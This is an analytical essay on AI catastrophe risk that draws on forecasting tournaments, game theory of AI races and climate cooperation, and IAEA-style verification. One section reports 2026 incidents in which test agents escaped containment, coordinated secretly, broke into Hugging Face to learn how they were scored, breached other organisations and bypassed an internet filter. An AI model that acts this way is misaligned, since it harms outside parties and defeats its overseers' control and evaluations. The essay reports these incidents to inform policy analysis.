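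Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that the experts and superforecasters ended up about as far apart as they had started, although the organisers had hoped that months of argument would bring them together. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, call this puzzling if the participants were weighing the evidence impartially. They think it more likely that people looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, particularly on questions so distant that they would never be shown to be wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

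This explanation also fits the tournament's finding that the participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators. They mostly expected the same things over the next few years and disagreed about what would follow. For a separate project in April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who were sceptical about the danger from AI and 11 who were worried about it. The two sides disagreed much less about the next thousand years than about this century, so a good part of their disagreement was about how soon AI might become dangerous.

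The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% of them, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, whose members have long worried about extinction from AI. Around half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Some participants later blamed the format, saying they wrote comments to mostly anonymous teammates, waited a week or more for replies, and by then had forgotten their own reasoning.

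The results so far don't justify trusting one group over the other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* checked the participants' accuracy on the 38 of 172 tournament questions that had an answer by mid-2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. An AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, while experts had given 8.6%. Both groups had also been too optimistic about climate technology. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

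The AI result somewhat favours the experts, because people who expected slow progress had less reason to fear a catastrophe this century. But the groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and accuracy barely correlated with views on long-term risk. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had already warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to this subject, because feedback comes slowly and nobody knows which short-term events are good predictors of long-term outcomes.

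### What the 2026 break-ins add

The LEAP experts gave their estimates shortly before the most serious AI incidents so far came to light. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large number of agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for AI developers. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scoring them.

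On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. In September another OpenAI agent got past an internet filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

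These incidents are evidence for some of the steps in the arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe. Without being asked to, agents broke out of their containment environments, attacked real companies and worked together in large numbers. Before 2026, a sceptic could reasonably have called such behaviour hypothetical.

The attacks are much weaker evidence for the later steps. They did no large-scale damage, and METR's account describes agents preoccupied with a test score, with no sign of a plan to harm people or take power. They also differ from nuclear near misses. In 1962, a Soviet submarine was one decision away from firing a nuclear torpedo, a weapon with known effects. Nobody knows how many further failures separate the break-in at Hugging Face from a disaster that kills millions, or whether one could lead to the other at all.

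The break-ins are more relevant to medium-sized disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about the chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median expert put it at 62% and the median superforecaster at 70%, while the public said 35%. Forecasters thought the most likely causes were cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure. Agents that break into companies by accident make that kind of event easier to imagine, and it would be serious but far smaller than a nuclear war.

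### The case that AI is a normal technology

The most influential sceptics are the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world over decades and left people in charge. They expect AI to spread slowly where mistakes can do serious harm, because organisations have to test new systems, retrain staff and satisfy regulators. They predict harms like those of earlier technologies, such as inequality, surveillance and lost jobs, and think these deserve more attention than extinction.

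They also doubt that an AI system that misreads its instructions could get far enough to cause a catastrophe, because an organisation would give a system important decisions only after it had done well on less important ones. For example, if a robot stole paperclips because someone had told it to fetch them quickly, the organisation would send it straight back to its designers.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the most reckless users determine how fast a technology spreads, and that cautious hospitals have little influence. It cites an untested update that led the chatbot Grok to call itself "MechaHitler", after which its owner briefly took it down and then restored it. Narayanan and Kapoor can point out that the dangerous behaviour in the break-ins of 2026 appeared in testing and training, where they said developers would catch it. Their critics can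 reply that the tests themselves harmed outsiders, so testing is less safe than the argument requires.

For accidents, Narayanan and Kapoor think nuclear power is a better comparison than nuclear weapons. An unsafe reactor mainly hurts the country that built it, so governments have good reason to regulate their own reactors and never raced to build dangerous ones. The comparison works well for an AI system that runs a local power grid or approves loans, but badly for agents that can reach computers anywhere. Such agents can harm outsiders, as in the test that affected Hugging Face but was run by another company.

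Narayanan and Kapoor's most important argument is that a catastrophe from AI systems that act against their developers' wishes is a speculative risk, meaning that the real danger may turn out to be zero and research can find out. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The true chance was always close to 0% or 100%, and further measurements would show which. Nuclear war is different, they argue, because its uncertainty comes from how events will unfold, and more study won't remove it. They add that insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules, but nobody has past cases or known rules from which to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe.

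One finding supports their distrust of the numbers better than anything in their essay. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds and gave examples such as the risk of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, according to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025). An employee of the institute suggested that experts and superforecasters would be less affected by how the question is asked, which seems likely. Until someone has checked, though, the difference between 2% and 4% deserves little weight.

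The AI Futures Project replies that risks don't divide cleanly into speculative and ordinary ones. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters once differed tenfold over the yearly risk of dying in one. Learning an unknown fact, such as whether China's leaders plan to invade Taiwan, could also change a nuclear estimate overnight. The group admits that AI is the harder case but considers the difference one of degree. It compares the demand for firmer evidence to the view some people held in early March 2020 that a global pandemic was too speculative to worry about because it required unproven assumptions.

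They are right about the line, since both risks mix missing knowledge with unpredictable events. The pandemic example is less convincing, because epidemiologists had seen earlier pandemics and could watch the virus spreading. Narayanan and Kapoor are also right that the basis for AI estimates is thinner. But if research could show whether the danger is zero, that is a reason to fund it soon. Narayanan and Kapoor more or less agree, since they want governments to make reducing uncertainty a first-rate policy goal.

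### Equal harm and equal priority

Nobody can currently show that the expected harm from AI equals that from climate change or nuclear war, but a government could still have good reason to treat a poorly understood risk as seriously as a well-understood one.

Suppose a minister thinks it equally likely that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is 0.1% or 10%. Her estimate should be the average, about 5%, which is slightly above the superforecasters' figure for nuclear war. She could dismiss the risk only if she were confident that the 10% figure was wrong, and the disagreement among experts makes that confidence hard to justify.

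Narayanan and Kapoor would object that the average of two guesses is still a guess. They would add that the minister doesn't know which policies reduce the risk, because limiting advanced AI to a few companies might leave everyone dependent on the same vulnerable systems. They also think a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

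These are good reasons to be careful about bans and licences, but they are much weaker as arguments against spending on research, monitoring and better defences, all of which Narayanan and Kapoor support. In their follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they accept that AI may give attackers the advantage for a time. They also accept that hospitals, schools and power grids are badly defended, and want governments to invest heavily in protecting them.

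*Radical Optionality* makes a similar case from the opposite starting point. It assumes that AI could transform society as deeply as the industrial revolution did, perhaps within ten years, and that nobody knows what the risks will be or how to manage them. It therefore argues that governments should now build the capacity to act, even if they don't yet know what they will need to do.

How long governments can safely wait depends on whether a smaller disaster would come first and prompt them to act. The LEAP forecasters disagreed about this, and some expected warning events to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. With climate change, governments have had decades of warnings and can still limit the damage by acting late. The nuclear powers had seen two cities destroyed before they negotiated any limits. AI might give similar warnings, but if progress is rapid,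 there may be only a few years between the first deadly accident and systems that nobody can control. Preparations such as trained inspectors, incident reporting and emergency plans would still be useful if the danger turned out to be small, so the case for starting them early doesn't depend on knowing how likely a disaster is.

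## Do states face the same cooperation problem?

States face only partly the same cooperation problem. Every country would benefit from a stable climate or from the prevention of an AI disaster, even if it had done nothing to help. Economists call such a benefit a public good because nobody can exclude a country from it and one country's use of it leaves no less for others. Each government is therefore tempted to free-ride, which means enjoying the benefit while leaving others to provide it, and there is no world government to tax or fine it for doing so. How strong the temptation is depends on how countries' separate efforts combine.

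### Three ways in which efforts combine

Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out in *From weakest-link to best-shot* that the smallest or the largest contribution to a public good sometimes determines how much of it is provided. Economists had assumed that contributions add up. The economist Scott Barrett later applied the distinction to world politics in *Why Cooperate?*. In the table, G is the amount of the good that everyone receives.

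| Kind of good | Rule | G if three states contribute 2, 5 and 9 | Typical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | G = the sum of contributions | 16 | Cutting greenhouse gases |
| Weakest link | G = the minimum | 2 | Eradicating a disease |
| Best shot | G = the maximum | 9 | Discovering a vaccine |

Every state except the biggest contributor can free-ride on a best-shot good. States have less reason to free-ride on a weakest-link good, because a state that does so reduces its own benefit. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted the least free-riding for weakest-link goods and the most for best-shot goods, and their laboratory experiments strongly supported this.

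Emission cuts are a total-effort good, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from. One country's efforts can even work against another's. Barrett explains in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) that when some countries cut pollution, their industries' costs rise and some polluting production moves abroad.

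Non-proliferation is closer to a weakest-link good, since a government that wants the bomb needs only one careless supplier. From the late 1980s, a network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, however strict other exporters were. The fit is imperfect because one country's failure prevents smallpox eradication entirely but only weakens non-proliferation. North Korea's bomb made the world more dangerous, but many other states still refrain from building one.

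AI safety includes all three kinds. Discovering how to keep advanced AI under control would be a best-shot good, because everyone could use a published method. Barrett gives the example of polio, where an American charity paid for research on both vaccines, which doctors now use all over the world. Money for shared research and monitoring is closer to a total-effort good. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes each actor's temptation to let others pay for safety investments that benefit everyone. Preventing an uncontrolled system from escaping is a weakest-link problem among the few developers able to build one, because a single careless developer can cause a disaster for everybody even if the others are careful.

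That last placement matters most for the risk of extinction. States are least tempted to free-ride on weakest-link goods, but the weakest link in AI may be harder to fix than it was for smallpox. The smallpox eradication campaign needed about $98 million in international aid and saved the world roughly $1.35 billion a year, according to figures cited in Barrett's 2006 chapter. Some poor countries lacked the means to eliminate the disease, but keeping it gave them no advantage over rivals, so outside money could solve the problem. The least careful AI developer may be one of the richest companies in the world, and it may be careless because skipping tests puts it ahead.

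If a state neglects precautions because it wants to come first, offering to pay for them won't help much. Barrett devotes a separate chapter of his book to mutual restraint, in which states agree on what they ought not to do. Limits on superpower arsenals belong in that category, and so would limits on an AI race.

### Why a climate free-rider can believe the science

Suppose, for illustration, that ten equal states can each pay 3 for a cut in emissions that is worth 1 to every state. A state that pays gets back only 1 from its own cut, so it ends up 2 worse off than if it hadn't paid, whatever the others do. If nobody pays, each state ends up with 0. If all ten pay, each receives 10 for its 3 and gains 7. But a state gains even more, 9, if it pays nothing while the other nine pay.

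This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does best by refusing to cooperate, whatever the others do, even though they would all be better off if everyone cooperated.

The ten governments can agree about everything and still fail to cooperate. Suppose new research shows that each cut is worth 2 to every state instead of 1. Full cooperation is now worth 17 to each, but each state still loses 1 on its own cut. The temptation to free-ride disappears only when a cut is worth more to a state than the 3 it gives up to make it. A very large country may be in that position. If it suffered 40% of the world's climate damage, a cut worth 10 in total would be worth 4 to it, and it would make the cut even if no other state did. Most countries are far too small for that, so persuading them that climate change is dangerous doesn't remove their reason to free-ride.

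### Why an AI race depends on what states believe

Suppose a state that could lead in AI gains P from racing, but racing adds a probability p of a disaster in which it would lose L. Holding back is better for the state only if pL is greater than P. If P is 10 and L is 1,000, again as an illustration, the threshold is p = 1%. A state that puts p at 0.1% expects to gain 10 and lose 1 by racing, so it races, while a state that puts p at 5% expects to lose 50, so it holds back. The two states have the same interests but choose differently because they disagree about the danger.

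Real estimates fall on both sides of such a line. The forecasts in the previous section did, although they were of the total risk from AI, not the risk that one state's racing adds. A LessWrong post, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, gives readers sliders for entering their own probability of doom. The same disagreement affects institutions. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* warns that an organisation setting safety standards would struggle to get states to adopt them without a global consensus on the risks.

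So evidence could solve the cooperation problem for AI, though it can't for climate. A government that came to believe p was 5% would stop racing because stopping was in its own interest, even without a treaty or a penalty.

Some free-riding remains, because the state in the example counts only its own losses. If each of ten states would lose 1,000 in a disaster, the world would lose 10,000, and the expected harm to the world from racing would exceed the gain at any p above 0.1%. A state that puts p at 0.5% is therefore acting rationally when it races, even though it leaves the other nine worse off in expectation. When p is between 0.1% and 1%, the AI problem looks much like the climate problem, and better evidence alone won't solve it.

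P also depends on what governments believe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the effect of superintelligence on relations between states as very hard to predict, and raises the question of whether people would remain in control. A government that doubted it could control the winning system would expect to gain much less from winning.

### What if the rival keeps racing?

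The example leaves out the most common argument for racing, that somebody else will do it anyway. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is dangerous enough to be a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, both sides prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome, but each would race if it expected the other to. Mutual restraint and a race between both sides are therefore both stable outcomes.

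RAND, an American research organisation, has published work on both sides of this question. Abraham, Kavner and Moon call their report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and loss of control to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

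Both descriptions can be right, depending on how much the states fear losing control. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a disaster. Pausing removes that risk if the state wins, but makes it less likely to win. Roussel and colleagues set the value of winning safely at 1 and measure the harm from losing control against it.

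The table applies their formulas to two evenly matched states, when the loser gets nothing and the stronger side usually wins.

| Cost of lost control, if winning is worth 1 | What the two states do |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Both race |
| Between about 1.6 and 8.9 | Each pauses if it expects the other to pause |
| Above about 8.9 | Each pauses whatever the other does |

The middle row is the trust dilemma. If the loser still got 30% of the value of winning, perhaps because new medicines and technologies spread to it, the two dividing lines would fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. That agrees with *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), which finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is more likely to bring victory. When the two states are unequal, it is also possible that the leader pauses because it fears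 a disaster and the laggard takes the chance to race.

These results show that racing isn't always in a state's interest, which is all Roussel and colleagues set out to prove. They don't show that the United States or China is near the point where it would pause. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The 15% is an assumption based on surveys of AI researchers. More importantly, both states in the model accept it. Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs to future work, although such differences determined the outcome in the example above.

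They also argue that governments increasingly fear a loss of control, citing open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit and the safety institutes that followed. That trend can reverse. They also cite President Biden's 2023 order requiring developers to share safety test results with the American government, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that this oversight disappeared when the administration changed.

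In one respect the AI problem is easier than the climate problem, because fewer states have to agree. Barrett's 2006 chapter describes two countries that share a polluted lake. Each can credibly threaten to start polluting again if the other does, since neither wants to clean up alone. In a large group, the threat is weak because carrying it out also hurts the countries that do so. After the United States refused to join the Kyoto Protocol, other countries went ahead without it. An agreement between the two leading AI powers would be more like the lake example. But as AI becomes cheaper, more states will be able to build dangerous systems, and this advantage will shrink.

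### Would a known danger line help?

Climate negotiators have tried to escape the prisoner's dilemma by agreeing on a threshold for dangerous warming, such as 2°C. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested whether such a threshold helps. They recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg and divided them into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 and another ten at €1, and contribute them to a common pool. Every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each member of the group. But if the pool fell short of a threshold, each member lost a much larger sum in a "catastrophe". Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged contributions, but neither the targets nor the pledges were binding. Nobody told them that the game was about the climate.

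Ten groups played each of four versions. Where the threshold or the loss was uncertain, a computerised spinning wheel chose it at the end.

| Version | Chips needed | Loss per student | Average contributed | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything known | 150 | €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Loss uncertain | 150 | €10 to €20 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold uncertain | 100 to 200 | €15 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
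| Both uncertain | 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

With a known threshold, 18 of the 20 groups succeeded, and in each of the two that failed, a single student had broken a pledge. With an uncertain threshold, 16 of the 20 groups contributed too little to have any chance of success. The other four had at most a 20% chance, and all four lost on the spin of the wheel.

The prices explain the difference. When a group needs exactly 150 chips and nine members have given 15 each, the tenth member's 15 chips cost her €6 and save her €15. When the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200, each extra chip within that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. The chip costs €1 and is worth €0.20 to the student who buys it, €0.15 from the lower risk plus the usual €0.05. It is worth €2 to the group as a whole, so the students again faced the same problem as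 the ten states.

The students also behaved rather like climate negotiators. Groups facing an uncertain threshold proposed higher targets than the others, 166 chips on average, but most students then gave less than they had pledged. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm. If this carries over to governments, they need to know what would trigger a catastrophe but don't need to agree on exactly how bad it would be.

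AI has no known threshold. Proposals such as OpenAI's 2023 plan for an inspectorate use a level of compute or capability, but regulators would choose that level for convenience. Nobody claims that models would begin to escape human control at exactly that point. The students knew more than AI negotiators would, because they knew the threshold lay between 100 and 200, while AI experts disagree about whether one exists. A threshold chosen by regulators needs inspectors to enforce it, whereas with a known threshold, according to Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe".

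If researchers did find the threshold, the discovery could greatly change an AI race. Crossing the threshold would raise p from almost zero to almost 100%, so even a state that had dismissed every vaguer warning would race up to it but not cross it.

Learning more about where the threshold lies might not improve cooperation for a long time. Barrett and Dannenberg's follow-up experiment, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, found that cooperation succeeded when uncertainty was a little below a certain level and failed when it was a little above. Barrett told Climate Central that scientists can never reduce the uncertainty about climate thresholds to nearly zero. AI researchers may do better, because they can experiment on the systems they build. But each new training method could move the threshold, and the most informative experiments might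 also be the most dangerous.

### Can safety research speed up a race?

One rich country could pay for safety research and everyone could use the results, but safer technology can also make states more willing to race. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) call this risk compensation in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. In the example above, a state that puts p at 1.5% expects to lose 15 for a gain of 10, so it holds back. If researchers then make the technology safer and cut p to 0.8%, the state expects to lose only 8, so it races, and the risk rises from zero to 0.8%.

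Stafford and colleagues' own model is more elaborate. Two states compete for a decisive advantage, and their technical knowledge grows by chance over time. In each round, a state can wait and learn more, deploy a weaker version of the technology that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The most powerful version is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. They define "enmity" as how bad losing to this particular rival would be for a state, compared with a disaster.

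In one example, enmity is fairly low and one state is ahead. When the most powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, both states act cautiously. When the chance is below about 17%, they always deploy the most powerful version. A safety improvement that lowers the chance from 18% to 16% therefore makes an eventual disaster more likely. Further improvements reduce the risk again, because the states are already as reckless as they can be.

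Stafford and colleagues chose the values behind these percentages, so the percentages don't measure how risky AI is. They also don't show that safety research is a bad idea. According to GovAI's summary of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the effect arises when competitors are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies. If developers already release their most powerful systems as soon as they can, making those systems safer reduces the risk. The danger is greatest when a developer is holding back out of fear and a partial fix removes that fear, which is a good reason to agree on limits before announcing the fix.

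In the model, more enmity between competitors never lowers the risk of disaster and often raises it. The United States would be unlikely to cut corners on safety to beat Britain to a new weapon, but Russia might do so to beat the United States. Better relations between rivals could therefore reduce the danger even without an agreement about AI.

### Who is doing the racing?

The discussion so far has been about states, but companies build nearly all the leading AI systems. In an essay for Just Security, written while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman described this as part of the "tragedy of AI governance", in which those with the most power to regulate AI have the least interest in doing so, and vice versa. Companies could slow down but want to compete, and many governments that would like them to slow down fear driving the industry abroad.

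Companies also have the money for AI research. Chesterman notes that in 2021 the American government set aside $1.5 billion for academic AI research outside defence, about what Google spent on its DeepMind laboratory alone.

A company has a stronger incentive to race than a state does. It can't lose more than it is worth, so it may ignore most of the harm a disaster would do to others. Suppose that, in the same illustration, a company stands to gain 10 but counts only 100 of the 1,000 in damage. Its dividing line rises from 1% to 10%, so it races even if its own scientists put p at 5%. Company heads might still hold back if they thought a disaster would kill them and their families. For less deadly disasters, only a government can make the company count the remaining 900, for example by making it liable for the damage or by requiring a licence.

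Governments are slow to control AI, partly because of a problem that Chesterman takes from the technology scholar David Collingridge. Early on, a new technology is easy to control, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are clear, control has become slow and expensive. Another difficulty is that international bodies are designed for states and often strongly oppose giving companies a seat. Chesterman sees two solutions, which are to include the companies or break them up.

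He is right that private ownership makes an international agreement harder, but "tragedy" suggests that nobody can escape the problem, and his own examples show that governments can control companies when they want to. China broke up its technology giants between 2020 and 2023, at a cost of trillions of dollars in share value, and the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China. So far, both governments have mostly used that power to compete with each other or to keep order at home. A government that wants to win the race can also use private companies as a convenient excuse for not cooperating.

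### Does visible damage bring states together?

People sometimes say that climate cooperation will become easier as the damage becomes visible, but that AI cooperation will not. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), a blog post about artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can), explains the reasoning but offers no data. Overfishing eventually leaves too few fish to catch, so cheating brings smaller and smaller gains, and fleets that meet every year can punish one another for it. The post claims that climate change works in much the same way but that AI does not, because there is always more capability to gain, the first country to build a decisive system might win for good, and rivals can't easily see each other's failures.

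The claim about climate is doubtful. A coal power station doesn't earn less because the world is hotter, so the reward for cheating doesn't shrink as it does at sea. Climate damage does make each emissions cut more valuable, but in the ten-state example no state changed course when that value doubled. The United States left the Paris Agreement despite a decade of worsening heat and floods. Cheaper solar panels and batteries help in a different way, by reducing the 3 that a state has to pay for a cut. Once that price is below 1, the state will make the cut whatever the others do.

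The claim about AI is also too strong. A serious accident could raise a sceptical government's estimate of p from 0.1% to above 1%, which would give that government its own reason to stop. The blog post similarly concedes that the prize for racing may be worth little if racers can't control what they build. It says evidence of failures could change the racers' incentives, but only if all of them see and believe it.

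For that to happen, the accident has to be small enough to survive and clear enough that rival governments draw the same lesson. A company can describe a failure as a bug it has since fixed, which lowers p again. The break-in at Hugging Face can be interpreted either way, because it was a warning about agents in general but also showed OpenAI a specific weakness to repair.

A disaster can also make the technology that caused it more attractive to states. Chesterman thinks the lack of an AI Hiroshima may be the greatest flaw in the IAEA comparison. But Hiroshima first led the Soviet Union to speed up its own bomb programme, and the IAEA was not founded until twelve years later. If an AI system shut down a country's power grid, other governments would be frightened, but their armed forces would also want such a system. The attack would raise these governments' estimates of both p and P, and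 a government frightened enough to stop would still want to know whether its rival had stopped too.

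## Could limits on AI be verified as nuclear limits are?

Governments that agree to limit AI need a way to verify that the others are complying. Inspectors could probably verify a limit on the largest training runs much as they verify limits on nuclear material, because such a run needs tens of thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. But while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has barely changed, better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given level of AI capability, so a limit that inspectors can check today might restrain very little within a few years.

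### How the IAEA checks a country

Safeguards begin when a country that has renounced nuclear weapons declares to the IAEA how much nuclear material it has and where, and describes the layout of its nuclear facilities. The country can lie, but Baker (2023) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that a duty to declare forces a dishonest government to tell much more detailed lies, which are easier to expose. Syria, for example, said it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration. The IAEA noted the contradiction in a report concluding that Syria had very likely tried to build a secret reactor.

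The second step is accounting, in which each facility's operator measures its material and keeps books. If a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg, it should end with 350 kg. If the operator finds only 349 kg, inspectors have to work out whether somebody took the missing kilogram or the scales were slightly off. This is hard in plants that handle powders and liquids in bulk. If a plant processed 8,000 kg a year and measured it to within 1%, inspectors couldn't rule out a loss of 80 kg from its books alone.

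With seals and cameras, inspectors don't have to remeasure everything at each visit. If a container's seal is intact and the camera shows that nobody has opened it, the last measurement is still valid.

Inspectors then visit to check the records. Most of their methods are simple, such as counting items, measuring them with a tape and tipping cans to test their weight. They also use radiation detectors and send samples to laboratories, which helps them find dummy items. They choose some items at random and sometimes arrive at short notice, so an operator can't know which material it could remove without being caught. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 sites.

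For decades, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on the sites that countries had declared, and Iraq came close to building a bomb despite their visits. In response, governments drew up the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that lets inspectors visit almost any location and swab surfaces for nuclear particles. The agency also studies satellite images and receives tips from national intelligence services.

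Finally, the agency reports to its Board of Governors, which is made up of member states. The Board decides whether a country has broken its agreement and can refer the case to the UN Security Council, but the agency cannot punish anyone.

Nuclear verification depends on access, as Iran has shown. In June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, the United States joined in, and the agency withdrew its inspectors. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% just before the attacks. A year later, the agency could not say how much of it remained or where it was. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that by November inspectors had still not seen an enrichment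 plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared the year before. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that at a Board meeting that month, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling".

### How much missing material matters?

Inspectors cannot measure the political aim of "no secret bombs," so the IAEA translates it into an amount of material and a length of time.

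The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive ...". This is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235, the uranium isotope that bombs use. The 60%-enriched uranium that the agency lost track of in Iran contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

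The length of time is based on how long a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb if it had already prepared everything else.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days |
| The same, as oxides or other pure compounds | As above | 1 to 3 weeks |
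| The same, inside used reactor fuel | As above | 1 to 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months |

Under the IAEA's rules, quoted in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, inspectors should notice a loss in about the time it would take to convert the material for use in a bomb. In a report on Iran, the IAEA (2026) gives its timeliness goal for highly enriched uranium as one month. For a store of such uranium, the aim of preventing secret bombs therefore becomes noticing within a month if 25 kg of uranium-235 is missing. The agency can then work out how often to visit and how many items to test.

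These numbers depend partly on what governments will pay for, as well as on technical judgment. One month between inspections is longer than the 7 to 10 days in the agency's own table, so a well-prepared state could in theory make its bomb parts between two visits, even if both were on time. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the agency's figure, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA adopted 4 kg, it would need to inspect about twice as often. Since the agency is chronically short of money, any proposal to change the figure is politically charged. The uranium figures date from the agency's first glossary, published in 1980.

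### The same steps for AI

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, went through 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate countries and looked for an AI counterpart to each. She considered how hard the counterpart would be to build, whether it would need international cooperation, who would be willing to run it and how soon it could start. She describes three of them in detail:

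- **A database of public information (high feasibility).** The IAEA's software gathers news, scientific papers and company announcements twice a day, and analysts check what it finds. An AI version could cover model releases, patents and chip shipments. Independent researchers could set it up without anyone's permission.
- **Voluntary reports (medium).** AI companies already publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities, risks and tests. They could also report incidents, say whether they take part in outside audits, and publish specific results from attempts to make their models misbehave.
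- **Hardware inventories (low).** Data centres would send a confidential list of their chips and other equipment to an international body. No such body exists, and it would need the authority to demand the lists.

Krawec's ratings measure how easy each tool would be to introduce, and the easier ones provide weaker evidence. A database of public information can't include a data centre that nobody has noticed, and a company that reports voluntarily can leave things out. Of the three, only the inventory would let an inspector discover that chips were missing. Public information and voluntary reports are useful to the IAEA largely because its analysts can compare them with a compulsory declaration.

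The table sets out how the main safeguards steps might carry over.

| Safeguards step | AI counterpart | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Lists of data centres, chips and planned large training runs | Nobody has the authority to demand them |
| Accounting | Matching the chips in each data centre with manufacturers' sales records | Finding chips sold before the system began |
| Seals and cameras | Tamper-proof records of how chips are used | The methods are still under development |
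| Inspection | Counting chips and comparing records with declared runs | Visits could expose commercial and military secrets |
| Report to the Board | Report to the governments that signed the agreement | They would have to agree on what counts as a serious breach |

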